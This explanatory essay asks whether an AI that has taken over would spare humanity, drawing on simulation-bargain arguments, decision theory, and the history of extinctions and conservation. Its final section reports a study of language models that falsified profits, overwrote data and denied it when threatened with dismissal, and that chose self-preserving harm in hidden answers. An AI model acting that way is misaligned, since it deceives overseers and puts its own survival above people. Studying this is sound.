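
Soares's third objection was that the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on something else. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would think it a bad trade to give up ten planets for one. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe would be worth more than two half its size, so even a one-for-one trade between branches would be a loss. Matolcsi replies that only a small minority would have to contribute, and that he intends to be one of them. He adds that people who warn that AI will kill everyone's children can't consistently refuse to spend a billionth of the future's resources on saving them.

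Commenters questioned whether anyone today can make such a promise. One compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honor a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. The reply was that future people would be spending on what they ultimately care about, so even a hundred-millionth might not seem trivial to them. Matolcsi finally promised only to argue for the plan and contribute to it if no unforeseen reason against it turns up.

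An uncertain promise still has some value to the AI. If the AI thinks the simulators have only an even chance of keeping their promise, the threshold for *p* rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6.

### Aliens as buyers

An AI could also trade directly with its payers. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. After his discussion with Matolcsi, he argued that the simulation plan is equivalent to such a sale. Suppose hidden simulators pay an AI two stars for leaving one to its creators. They could instead reveal themselves, buy the people for one star and give them another. Either way, the AI gains one star, the people have one, and the payers give up two.

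This kind of sale could take a very long time. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light-years away, because if aliens were more common, some would already have taken Earth. From that distance, they and the AI would meet in about 50 million years if both started now and expanded at almost the speed of light. A patient AI could wait that long, but one with a discount rate of just 0.001 percent a year would value the payment at less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ of its eventual worth. Simulators could pay as soon as the AI had changed its code, so their offer might still interest an impatient AI.

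The weakest step is the assumption that the highest bidder would be kind. Some aliens might want to give people a pleasant life, but others might want them for their own purposes and alter them accordingly. Soares expects few of the bidders to be friendly to people. He advises expecting oblivion after an AI takeover or, failing that, something weird.

Some commenters preferred an insurance pool. Every evolved species faces some risk of losing control to its own AI, so species that keep control could pay the other species' AIs to spare them. One commenter guessed that evolved life would control about half of all resources, and thought even a thousandth would probably be enough to prevent the worst killing. Soares expected the premiums to be high because the members' failures would be correlated. He also thought members might use fewer resources by recreating a lost species in their own simulation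 than by paying the AI that killed it. If they did, the AI would gain nothing by sparing anyone.

### When a choice is evidence

No court could enforce a pool like this, and its members might never be able to contact one another. Each would have to contribute because it expected others who reasoned the same way to contribute too. This is the idea behind evidential cooperation, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose.

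Whether outsiders could pay for human survival depends on how the agent makes decisions. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, contrast two theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that goes with the best range of outcomes. Causal decision theory does the same, but holds fixed everything the agent can't control.

Suppose an AI can give up one unit of value to spare a group that distant agents care about, and those agents can do something worth 100 units to the AI. The AI can't influence them, but if they think much as it does, its decision to help is evidence that they help too. If deciding to spare the group raises its estimate of the chance that they help from 50 to 52 percent, the expected gain under evidential decision theory is two units. That exceeds the one unit given up, so the AI should spare the group. Under causal decision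 theory, only the unit given up counts.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggested that this reasoning would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilization. Soares replied that the reasoning had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

The weakest step is the assumption that the agents are similar. A dominant AI has most in common with other dominant AIs, and most of those may have no interest in people. The agents most likely to want people spared are evolved species and the AIs that serve them, and a dominant AI may learn very little about its own decisions from theirs. Matolcsi claimed that our willingness to give up resources in exchange is partly what would save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue a woman and says they would do the same if they were big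 and strong. The child and the firefighter may think alike in some small way, but the child deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi replied that the comparison doesn't fit if those giving up the resources are genetic copies of people alive today. An AI with alien goals would have no such close tie to the people who wanted to save its victims.

An AI also might not reason evidentially. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a theory of this general kind may maximize expected value as the theory defines it, but that agents who follow it may not acquire more resources. So competition between AIs wouldn't necessarily favor those that cooperate with strangers they can never meet.

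### What a small payment would buy

All these arguments are much stronger when the AI gives up very little by sparing people. If it would give up a trillionth of what it values and simulators would give it a billionth in return, it should accept even if it sees only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is in a simulation. The same reasoning applies if the AI doubts that there is an alien buyer, or is only weakly correlated with distant agents. In his comments, Christiano makes this point about cooperation in general and adds that people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

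Outsiders can't offer an AI enough to spare people if sparing them means giving up a lot. In the earlier race with monthly doubling, an AI that waited a month to spare people would lose one sixth of everything. If it thought there was a 10 percent chance that it was in a simulation, the simulators would have to offer it one and a half universes to make up for that loss. Matolcsi accepts that his plan wouldn't prevent mass killing during a takeover, because ten planets are worth almost nothing compared with a better chance of winning the universe.

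A low price also makes it easier for others to outbid the people who want to save us. Soares imagines an AI in another branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker will turn its last planet into staples. The paperclip-maker can trade Earth only once, so it would have no reason to prefer the human offer unless it was larger.

Even a successful payment might not keep anyone physically alive, because the AI would choose whichever form of survival gained it the most. Matolcsi would pay ten planets if the AI left people alone, minus a penalty for those it killed. He would pay two if it permanently left some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran conscious uploads of them. The extra eight planets are meant to give the AI a reason to keep people alive. But if doing so delayed the AI by a month, the AI would lose more than ten billion stars,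 even at the bottom of Ord's range. It would take the two planets for uploads unless the extra payment for living people was billions of times larger.

Aliens who arrived millions of years later might have even less influence over how the AI treated people now. Stored minds would take up almost no space, so the AI might keep them for the small chance of a buyer and build over the Earth in the meantime. One commenter on Matolcsi's post thought an AI might quickly scan people's brains and revive humanity a few years later, because it would be surprising for the AI to let Earth's present inhabitants slow it down. The prospect of payment would keep those inhabitants alive only if buyers wanted living people, not just copies, and the AI foresaw this before it began to build.

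## How people have treated weaker groups and other species

People have often had a weaker group or another species at their mercy, much as a dominant AI would have people at its mercy. We can learn from these cases whether a small concern for the weaker side is enough in practice to save it, and what can prevent that. They are weak evidence about strict indifference, because most people mind at least slightly when a people or a species dies out.

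### Rulers who gain from killing

In *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), the economists Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner treat mass killing as a decision the group in power makes because it expects to gain. Their later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (2016), describes the mass killings of the last fifty years as planned and usually coming at the end of civil wars.

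The rulers gain because fewer people are left to claim a share of the country's income from resources like oil and diamonds, but they lose whatever they would have earned from the victims' work.

Suppose a country has 10 million people, 6 million of them in the ruling group, and shares its rents equally among everyone. If the rents are $10 billion a year, the ruling group gets $6 billion. If the group killed a million of the others, it would be two-thirds of the remaining population and get about $6.67 billion, but it would lose the taxes those people would have paid.

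| Yearly rents | How the country divides them | Yearly tax from each victim | Ruling group's net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Equally per person | $100 | $567 million |
| $10 billion | Equally per person | $1,000 | −$333 million |
| $1 billion | Equally per person | $100 | −$33 million |
| $10 billion | The rulers keep everything | $100 | −$100 million |

The example leaves out the victims' resistance, the risk of punishment and any reluctance to kill, all of which matter a great deal in practice. But it points in the same direction as three of Esteban and colleagues' predictions. They expect mass killings mostly where resource rents are large, where workers produce little, and where institutions limit how much of the rents the rulers can keep. They also expect more killing in polarized countries, where large groups face each other. A group with 1 percent of the population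 could claim only 1 percent of the rents, so the country's rulers would gain little by destroying it.

Rulers who keep everything have no reason to reduce the number of claimants until they expect someone to make them share, so the last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. According to the 2016 chapter, mass killings sometimes follow outside constraints on the rulers. Rwanda fits this part of the account. In 1993 its government signed a peace agreement that obliged it to share power with a mostly Tutsi rebel movement, and in 1994 extremists in the government organized the genocide of the Tutsi. But Rwanda had no oil and few other rents to divide, so it fits the rest of the account less well.

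Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data for countries and for individual ethnic groups, and found that oil, gas and diamonds are associated with mass killing. But such killings are rare, and countries that depend on oil often also have weak courts and a history of coups, so it is hard to tell how much of the killing is due to resource rents.

An AI that had taken over would soon have no use for human work, so it would lose the main reason the rulers in the model have for keeping people alive. But no institution could make it share its income with people, so it would also lack the rulers' main reason for killing them. A deal between people and the AI could give the AI that reason if it owed every living person a yearly income, because each death would then save it money. If it instead owed humanity a fixed sum, it would save nothing until the last person was dead.

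### Peoples in the way and peoples left alone

The victims in this model are numerous enough to claim a large share, but uncontacted peoples, who avoid all lasting contact with outsiders, are too few to ever claim much. No modern state has reason to fear them either. If a small concern for a group were always enough to protect it when the stakes are small, these peoples should be safe.

Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries in its report *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), and resource extraction threatens 96 percent of them. About 95 percent live in the Amazon, with 124 in Brazil. Logging directly threatens nearly 65 percent of the groups, mining more than 40 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent, and many face several of these at once. The organization expects more than 90 groups to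 disappear within ten years if nobody stops what is now happening on their land. That forecast deserves more caution than the list of threats because it rests on the campaigners' judgment of each case.

Hardly any of the outsiders who enter the land of uncontacted peoples want them dead. They want the timber, gold or pasture there. Most of the deaths that follow are from disease. In the Brazilian Amazon, according to Survival International, disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people, because they have no immunity to common infections. Good intentions do little to prevent these deaths. Missionaries care about these peoples, but want to save their souls more than to leave them alone. They seek out more than one in six of the groups, and missionaries have set off deadly epidemics before.

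People sometimes fail to spare a weaker group even when they know it is there. About 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live in the forests of Halmahera, a nickel-rich Indonesian island. Survival International says that the mining companies there have known about them for at least a dozen years. After a public campaign that began in 2023, one major partner withdrew from the mining. Its reasons aren't clear from the outside, but the risk to its reputation may have mattered more than any new concern for the Hongana Manyawa.

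The best-known exception is North Sentinel, an island of about 60 square kilometers in the Indian Ocean, which belongs to India. The Sentinelese who live there probably number no more than a few hundred and drive visitors away with bows and arrows. India stopped sending official parties with gifts in the 1990s and bans anyone from coming within about nine kilometers. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and India didn't retaliate either time.

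India's treatment of the Sentinelese is one of the closest historical cases to the argument this discussion began with. India could do as it liked with their home, North Sentinel Island. The Sentinelese can't threaten India and have nothing it wants to buy. India spares them anyway, apparently because enough people there and elsewhere would mind if it didn't. It gives up very little by doing so, since the island makes up only about one part in 55,000 of its land, is surrounded by reefs, and has no natural harbor.

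Outsiders have been less willing to spare the people of neighboring islands where the land is worth more. In 1858 the British built a penal colony around the fine harbor of Port Blair, on land where the Great Andamanese lived. Disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from perhaps 5,000 people to a few dozen. India, which protects the Sentinelese at almost no expense, now plans a huge industrial port on Great Nicobar, home of the mostly uncontacted Shompen. Survival International warns that the project could wipe them out. These are only a few islands, and the Sentinelese were unusually hostile to visitors, which must have helped keep settlers and their diseases away. Still, the pattern is what you would expect if outsiders' concern for these groups is real but small.

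### The price of saving species

In *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (2012), Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated that it would cost $0.875 billion to $1.23 billion a year for a decade to move every threatened bird species at least one category closer to safety on the Red List, the standard international ranking of extinction risk. Governments and charities were providing 12 percent of that. Including other threatened animals and plants raised the total to between $3.41 billion and $4.76 billion a year.

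Protecting the places where threatened species live would cost far more. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that it would cost $65.1 billion a year to protect the 11,731 sites that matter most for birds, and $76.1 billion with sites for other species included. The larger figure was about 0.1 percent of world output in 2012, which was about $75 trillion. In *What is the true cost of conservation worldwide?* (2012), McCarthy said the total was less than a fifth of what consumers spend on soft drinks.

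These figures are extrapolated from the needs of 211 threatened bird species and the running costs of 396 conservation sites in 50 countries, according to Mongabay's *Saving the world's species from oblivion will cost around $80 billion* (2012). Later estimates are much higher because they include more. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by Deutz and colleagues, counted the reform of farming, forestry and fishing as well as parks and reserves. It put the need at $722 billion to $967 billion a year by 2030, against spending of $124 billion to $143 billion. The gap between need and spending was still less than 1 percent of world output.

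The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of finance for nature 2026* (2026) reports that $220 billion went into nature-based solutions in 2023, while $7.3 trillion went into activities that directly harm nature. Of that $7.3 trillion, $2.4 trillion was public subsidies for industries such as fossil fuels and agriculture, according to Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* (2026).

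| | Yearly amount | Share of world output that year |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on threatened birds, 2012 | $105–148 million | 1.4–2 millionths |
| Needed for threatened birds, 2012 | $0.875–1.23 billion | 12–16 millionths |
| Needed for all threatened species, 2012 | $3.41–4.76 billion | 45–63 millionths |
| Needed for their most important sites, 2012 | $76.1 billion | 0.1 percent |
| Invested in nature-based solutions, 2023 | $220 billion | 0.2 percent |
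| Invested in activities that harm nature, 2023 | $7.3 trillion | 7 percent |

The ratio of more than 30 to 1 in the last two rows measures how much larger the side effects of ordinary business are than the effort to offset them. It is weak evidence of how much people like or dislike wildlife. The $7.3 trillion pays for energy, food and buildings, and nobody invests it in order to hurt wildlife. People also fund nature-based solutions partly for their own benefit, since forests and wetlands provide clean water and protect against floods.

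The first row is the most useful for judging the argument about AI. People spent more than a millionth of world output on threatened birds alone, which is over a million times the $100 a year that Christiano uses to illustrate a trillionth, and roughly 100,000 times the share that a patient AI would lose through a month's delay. Saving all threatened species would take about three to four million times the share the AI would lose. Critics are right that humanity lets species die although saving them would be cheap by ordinary standards, but the share people would have to give up is still enormous compared with the AI's, and an agent that refuses to give up one part in 20,000 may still be willing to give up one part in a billion.

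But birds are a favorable example, because people like them much more than most living things and a few enthusiasts provide a good part of the money. Nobody spends a millionth of world output on threatened beetles. The figures are good evidence that humanity cares that much about some weaker beings, but they don't show which ones, if any, an AI would favor.

### Extinction without intent

IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, estimated in its 2019 global assessment that about a million species face extinction. It concluded that changes in land use had done the most damage to nature on land and in fresh water since 1970, followed by hunting, logging and other harvesting. In the sea, fishing had done the most damage.

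People can wipe out a species without wanting to. A farmer who clears a forest usually doesn't care either way about the frogs in it. Hunters and fishermen mean to kill animals, but they would much rather the species survived so that they could catch more next year. Americans still shot passenger pigeons for meat until none were left in the wild, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

People sometimes exterminate a species deliberately. Tasmania's government paid a bounty for more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in 1936. But people may accidentally wipe out even a species they hate. The Rocky Mountain locust ruined farms across the American West in the 1870s and was extinct by the early twentieth century. Farmers had tried many ways to kill the swarms, but the species probably died out because settlers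 plowed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

Introduced animals have done similar harm, though the sailors who brought rats and cats to islands had no plans for the birds there. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, in which the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tries to estimate the risk from AI by looking at comparable events, takes a rough estimate of this harm from research on islands. Each species of predatory mammal that arrives on an island raises the chance that a given bird species there dies out by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals have no measurable effect.

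Habitat loss is the part of the record most relevant to people facing an indifferent AI. A dominant agent can wipe out a species even if it gains nothing from the species' death, because its other work changes the place where the species lives. Waste heat from an AI's industry could endanger people in the same way. But settlers who drained a marsh often didn't know what lived there, while an AI that had just taken over from people would certainly know about them.

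### Species that people saved

People are surprisingly good at saving a species once they notice it is about to disappear and somebody takes responsibility for it. In a 2021 study, *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam and colleagues asked experts to judge what would have happened to the most endangered birds and mammals if nobody had acted. The researchers concluded that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions since 1993. In the same period, 15 bird and mammal species died out or probably died out, so without conservation there would have been about three to four times as many extinctions.

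The experts had to estimate what would have happened without conservation, which nobody could observe, and people who work in conservation may overrate its effect. But there is little doubt in some cases, such as the California condor. Only 22 condors were left by 1982. Many others had died from shooting or poisoning, some of them after swallowing lead from hunters' bullets in the carcasses they ate. Wildlife officials had caught all the remaining wild birds by 1987. They bred the birds in zoos and began releasing their young in 1992. There are now more than 500 condors.

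The Guam kingfisher lived only in captivity for more than 30 years. Brown tree snakes, which probably reached Guam in military cargo, ate nearly all the island's forest birds, and zoos took in the last 29 kingfishers in the 1980s. In 2024, conservationists released a few on a different Pacific island because the snakes still make Guam unsafe for them.

These rescues cover two of the forms of sparing that an AI might choose between. The condors more or less got their habitat back, while the kingfishers got a shelter. People so often settle for less than the habitat because protecting the sites would cost around 19 times as much as the work on the species themselves, according to McCarthy and colleagues' figures. Zoos also freeze cells from endangered animals, which is cheaper still and a little like storing a scan of someone's brain. Freezing cells preserves the option of bringing a species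 back but doesn't keep any animal alive.

### Why cheap rescues don't happen

Both the losses and the rescues are easier to understand if you ask whose resources are at stake. People who say that humanity could save a forest tribe for almost nothing are comparing the value of the timber with everything humanity has, but loggers compare it with what they themselves have.

Suppose that leaving a tract of forest alone would mean forgoing timber worth $1 million a year. Brazil produces a little over $2 trillion a year, so the timber is about half a millionth of its income. If Brazil were a single agent willing to give up a millionth of its income for the people in the forest, it would leave the trees standing. But for a company that earns $2 million a year, the same timber is half of its income. Even if its owners were willing to give up a thousandth of that income, a share a thousand times as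 large as Brazil's, they would still cut down the trees.

A government can correct this by banning the logging, as Brazil's laws largely do on Indigenous land, but someone then has to enforce the ban in a remote forest against people who gain a lot by breaking it. Survival International finds that the law generally favors uncontacted peoples but that enforcement is often weak. Drug traffickers alone threaten more than 30 percent of these groups.

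The benefits of saving a species are also spread across many people, each of whom gains only a little. If 100 million people would each give a dollar a year to keep a bird species alive, it is worth $100 million a year to them. A developer who would make $10 million by building on its last nesting ground might still get to build, because he will hire lawyers to get that $10 million and almost nobody will go to a public hearing over a dollar. Everyone could be better off if the bird's admirers paid him to build elsewhere, but someone would first have to organize them.

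People have also harmed other groups and species out of ignorance. Biologists haven't named most of the world's species, and settlers had no way to know that the Rocky Mountain locust, which ranged over half a continent, bred only in a few river valleys. In the Amazon, contact with outsiders killed people through disease long before anyone understood immunity.

### What a single AI would lack

Vladimir Nesov builds on such explanations in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that people now fail to protect a species only when it is hard to preserve. It can be hard to make people aware of what they are doing to the species, to coordinate its protection, or to put up with the damage the species does. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage would find all of this easy.

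He is right about the first two if there is only one AI. It would bear the whole loss from sparing people and get the whole benefit, so it could compare the two directly. No part of it would earn half its income by cutting down someone's forest. It would know that its industry was heating the planet and what that would do to people. If it had the same one-millionth concern as Brazil in the example, it would act as Brazil would if Brazil were a single agent, and it would have to give up much less to spare people.

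An elephant that tramples a field harms a poor farmer a great deal but hardly harms humanity as a whole, and a dominant AI could tolerate much worse damage from us. But people might build a rival AI, a kind of threat that elephants don't pose to us, and an AI that hadn't yet secured its position could not ignore that. Wolves and thylacines posed a far smaller threat to people, who still hunted them while they were a nuisance. Europeans have since let wolves return to places where few farmers still depend on sheep.

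Several AIs would have some of humanity's coordination problems, since each might gain by letting another make the sacrifice. A commenter on Nesov's post also points out that early on, an AI in a hurry might find it most efficient to convert the biosphere into computers at once, and would give little weight to people's long-term survival. Much like the logger, that AI would still have few resources, so whatever it gave up for people would be a large part of what it had.

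Nesov also considers animals that people keep in large numbers and treat badly, such as factory-farmed chickens, which suffer as a side effect of producing cheap meat. Conquerors likewise mistreated the conquered while extracting work from them. Nesov thinks a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to treat them this way. This is a fair argument about exploitation, but being useful can also protect a group. Chickens are in no danger of extinction because people want something from them, whereas horses became scarce on farms when tractors took over their work.

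So Nesov's argument removes most of the excuses for humanity's failures, and the outcome then depends on concern, as he accepts. Another commenter replied that the concern has to be strong enough to make the thing happen. A billionth of its concern might be enough for a lone AI that had secured its position, while humans with many thousands of times more concern have often failed because of the obstacles just described.

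### How far to trust the comparison

Some people argue from the record alone, without examining the mechanisms, that because humans drove many species to extinction, we should expect a more intelligent agent to do the same to us. To work out what this argument implies, Freitas-Groff treats the arrival of a much more capable species as a reference class (a set of past events that a new event resembles) and asks how often other species died out as a result.

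About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached their part of the world, though scientists still argue about how much of this was due to changes in climate. Among large and medium-sized mammals, about a third of species died out. Using the Red List, Freitas-Groff projects that 16 percent of mammal species could be gone within a century.

He then adjusts the 50 percent, because humans aren't the only clever species and, as far as he knows, no other great ape has caused an extinction. There are eight species of great apes, including humans, so he divides by eight and gets 6.25 percent. If all 450 or so primate species count as clever, the figure falls to 0.11 percent. He combines many such estimates for the first 50 years and gets 6.7 percent with an ordinary weighted average and 0.5 percent with a geometric one, which gives small values more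 influence.

The adjustment makes sense if you want to know whether a clever new agent will become dominant. In a footnote, Freitas-Groff repeats Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. But an AI that has taken over is already dominant, and the harmless apes aren't evidence of how dominant agents behave. Only the undivided figures are relevant to that question, and they all come from one species, so the thousands of extinct animals still amount to a single example.

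The undivided figures give the share of species that died out, which would be the chance of human extinction only if humans were like a species drawn at random. In some ways we are worse off than a random species, since we might be a threat to an AI and live exactly where its industry would begin, but in other ways we are better off, since an AI would know about us, could talk to us and might have learned some of its values from us. The other great apes may be a closer match, because people know them well and sympathize with them. Freitas-Groff quotes Bostrom's comparison of humanity's future to the fate of the gorillas. All seven species of these apes are still alive, but the Red List classes each as endangered or critically endangered.

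He anticipates the objection that people destroyed other species through hunting, disease and overharvesting, which may have no counterpart in AI. He answers that in each case a species was expanding and using its surroundings without regard for its neighbors, and that an AI might do that too. This seems right for an indifferent AI, but the comparison was supposed to help us predict whether an AI would be indifferent, and his answer assumes that it would be. He doesn't know whether the resulting figures are too high or too low. An AI's advantage over us might be much greater than ours over other animals, but people also get to design the AI, which other animals could not do with us.

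Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the class of newly dominant species and combines it with several others, including past inventions, defective products, and known threats such as asteroids. Depending on how he combines them, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and his estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from 5 to 60 percent. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and the numbers a starting point. These ranges are too wide to show whether a dominant AI would spare us. Freitas-Groff points out that in the combined estimates, the expected share of control is well above the chance of extinction, but that gap comes from the other classes. For newly dominant species alone, his ordinary averages over 50 years are nearly equal, at 6.7 percent for extinction and 6 percent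 for resources taken over.

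## Experiments and incidents that test sparing at a small cost

Experimenters can vary how much people must give up to spare a weaker party and see who stops sparing it, which we can't do with historical cases such as the extinction of other species. They have now tried this with AI agents as well as with people. None of their subjects had the secure power and settled goals that a dominant AI would have. The people were playing for small sums, and the AI agents were working on tasks that someone else had set, often after a warning that they might not survive. So the experiments can help us understand how concern for the weaker party changes with the size of the sacrifice and the pressure on the agent, but not how an agent would behave once it was dominant.

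### The price of a mouse

*Morals and Markets*, a 2013 paper by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, reports an experiment in which people could take 10 euros and let a laboratory mouse die, or take nothing and save it. The mice were young and healthy, but the laboratory no longer needed them because they lacked certain genetic traits. Participants first saw a picture of a mouse and a video of how the laboratory would kill it. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 percent of the 124 people who chose alone accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less.

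Other participants traded in two markets. In the smaller one, a single buyer and a single seller bargained over a mouse. If they agreed on a price, both made money and the mouse died. In the larger one, seven buyers faced nine sellers. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that 72 percent accepted a mouse's death in the smaller market and 76 percent in the larger, where the average price fell to 5.10 euros.

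The larger market had two more sellers than buyers, so a seller who refused could expect the buyer to find someone else. Refusing would save one mouse, but another might die in its place. A race between AIs is similar in this respect, because an AI that slowed down alone for people's sake might not save anyone.

But the markets may have had less effect than these figures suggest. People who decided alone chose once, while traders had repeated chances to give in. Someone with a 10 percent chance of giving in each time would have a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten tries.

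In every setting, some people refused the money. *Markets Tempt*, a personal page that quotes the paper, reports that 22.2 percent never traded in the smaller market and 24.1 percent never traded in the larger one. In a separate group that chose alone from a list of prices, 27.1 percent refused even 50 euros. About 54 percent had refused 10 euros, so raising the price fivefold roughly halved the share who saved the mouse.

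These prices, like the sums needed to save species, are high compared with those in the argument about AI. For a student who lives on 10,000 euros a year, 10 euros is a thousandth of a year's income, while a billionth of that income is a thousandth of a cent. Someone who takes 10 euros may still care enough about a mouse to give up one euro to save it, so the results don't show that nearly half of people are indifferent to mice.

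### People who would rather not know

People who give money away in experiments may care what happens to others, or they may just dislike feeling selfish. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tried to separate these two motives in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

In the simple version of one experiment, people chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split, giving up $1 so that the stranger would gain $4.

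In another version, the person can see their own payoff but not the stranger's. Taking the $6 is equally likely to leave the stranger with $1, as before, or with $5. In the second case, taking the $6 is also better for the stranger. The person can find out which case it is for free by clicking a button.

More than four in ten people didn't click. When the two people's interests conflicted, only a little over a third chose the equal split. Each group had a few dozen people at most, but Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title, confirmed the finding in an experiment where even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what.

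If people cared only about how much money each side received, those willing to choose the equal split in the simple version would have clicked.

| What the person does | Own average payoff | Stranger's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $6 without looking | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Looks, and gives up a dollar only if it helps the stranger | $5.50 | $5.00 |

On average, a person who looks gives up 50 cents and the stranger gains $2. Most people accepted the same one-to-four rate when they couldn't avoid knowing.

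In a third version, two people chose for one stranger, who got the bad payoff only if both chose it. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), each was then much more likely to choose selfishly than someone choosing alone. The trade-off hadn't changed here either. If the other person chooses the equal split, your choice makes no difference, and if they don't, you can still give the stranger four dollars by giving up one.

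So people's concern depends partly on whether they know about the harm and feel responsible for it. The rule that weighs an agent's concern against its cost share treats that concern as fixed. An agent like the people who didn't click would be less concerned in practice than it seemed under observation. Training could produce such an AI if it mainly penalized choices that looked harmful.

This is only a possibility, because people probably avoid the button to protect their opinion of themselves, and an AI may have no such motive.

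### An agent that ignores everything except its task

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test for agents trained by reward. The agent moves around a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbors, under rules taken from John Conway's Game of Life. It can create and remove cells, and it earns points for a task such as building a pattern in a marked place. The grid also contains patterns unrelated to the task. The agent neither gains nor loses points for what happens to them, so it is indifferent to them by design.

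Wainwright and Eckersley found that the agents they trained were good at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects. The agents had no use for most of what they destroyed.

Measuring the damage is hard because the patterns keep changing after the agent stops. A small disturbance can grow long afterward, and a count taken when the agent stops would miss most of that growth. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a follow-up, explains that SafeLife keeps the world running for a series of steps after the episode ends and averages its state over them.

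As in the formal models, an indifferent agent avoids even a trivial loss, however well it does at its task. If it loses 0.1 points per step, and walking around a pattern takes two extra steps, it breaks through the pattern to avoid losing 0.2 points. If breaking the pattern lost it 0.3 points, it would walk around.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a remedy of this sort, taking points from the agent during training for its impact on the world. The agent has to change something to do its task, so if a general penalty is too heavy, it may do best by standing still. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Alex Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli, 2020) used a more indirect penalty in the same world. Its agent lost points when an action changed how well it could pursue some other, randomly generated goal. The agent still completed its task and avoided many of the side effects,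 with only a modest loss of performance. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* instead trained a separate safety agent on the side-effect scores, so that what it learned could carry over to new tasks.

These results supported both sides of the later argument. Indifferent agents wrecked things for trivial gains, and a small penalty, which acts like a small amount of concern, prevented much of the damage. But the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to protect, could measure it exactly, and could retrain the agent if the penalty failed. They also chose what the agent cared about, and the dispute about AI is largely over whether developers can do that.

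SafeLife is now mostly of historical interest because developers build most of their agents from language models, whose training text includes a great deal about what people value. Unlike a SafeLife agent, which has no concept of a pattern mattering to anyone, a language model can explain why a hospital needs electricity. Researchers therefore now study whether such a model will cause harm that it can describe.

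### Models that expect someone to shut them down

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that had to choose between their own survival and people's interests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results describe a generation that developers have since replaced.

Lu and colleagues began with a case study in which a model managed a company's accounts. They warned the model in its instructions that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses and that perhaps nobody was fully monitoring its work. The model then reported on five years of figures, two with profits and three with losses. They ran the case study five times with each of four models.

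In the two profitable years, every report was accurate. The model reported a false profit in 7 of the 20 runs in the first losing year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. It often also overwrote the original data. When Lu and colleagues later asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them, even when shown evidence.

The rise from 7 to 14 is consistent with the models responding to a growing threat of dismissal. But the company's losses grew more serious along with the threat, so the rise is weaker evidence of a wish to survive than it looks. A model might also fake a profit because it has learned to produce the results its employer wants.

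Lu and colleagues then wrote 1,000 short scenarios with the help of another model. In each, an AI system faces a crisis, such as a more efficient competitor, and must choose between acting ethically, which may lead to its shutdown, and saving itself in a way that could harm society. They asked 20 models for two answers to each scenario, one to show users and a hidden one that would guide what the model actually did.

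| Model | Chose harm in the public answer | Chose harm in the hidden answer | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude-Opus-4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

The models differed widely. Thirteen of the 20 chose harm in more than 40 percent of their hidden answers, and five did so in fewer than 3 percent.

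The hidden answers are hard to interpret. Asking a model for one thought to show people and another to conceal from them is more or less asking for a story about a deceptive machine, so the model is likely to make the two differ. One of the Qwen models even reversed the expected pattern, choosing harm in a quarter of its public answers and almost never in its hidden ones. The accounting case is better evidence, although it covers only four models, because the models falsified reports without anyone asking them for a hidden thought.

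Lu and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with self-preservation. Models tended to make more harmful choices when this pattern was stronger, and changing its strength changed how often they did so. This suggests developers might be able to detect and reduce this behavior, at least in models whose inner workings they can access.

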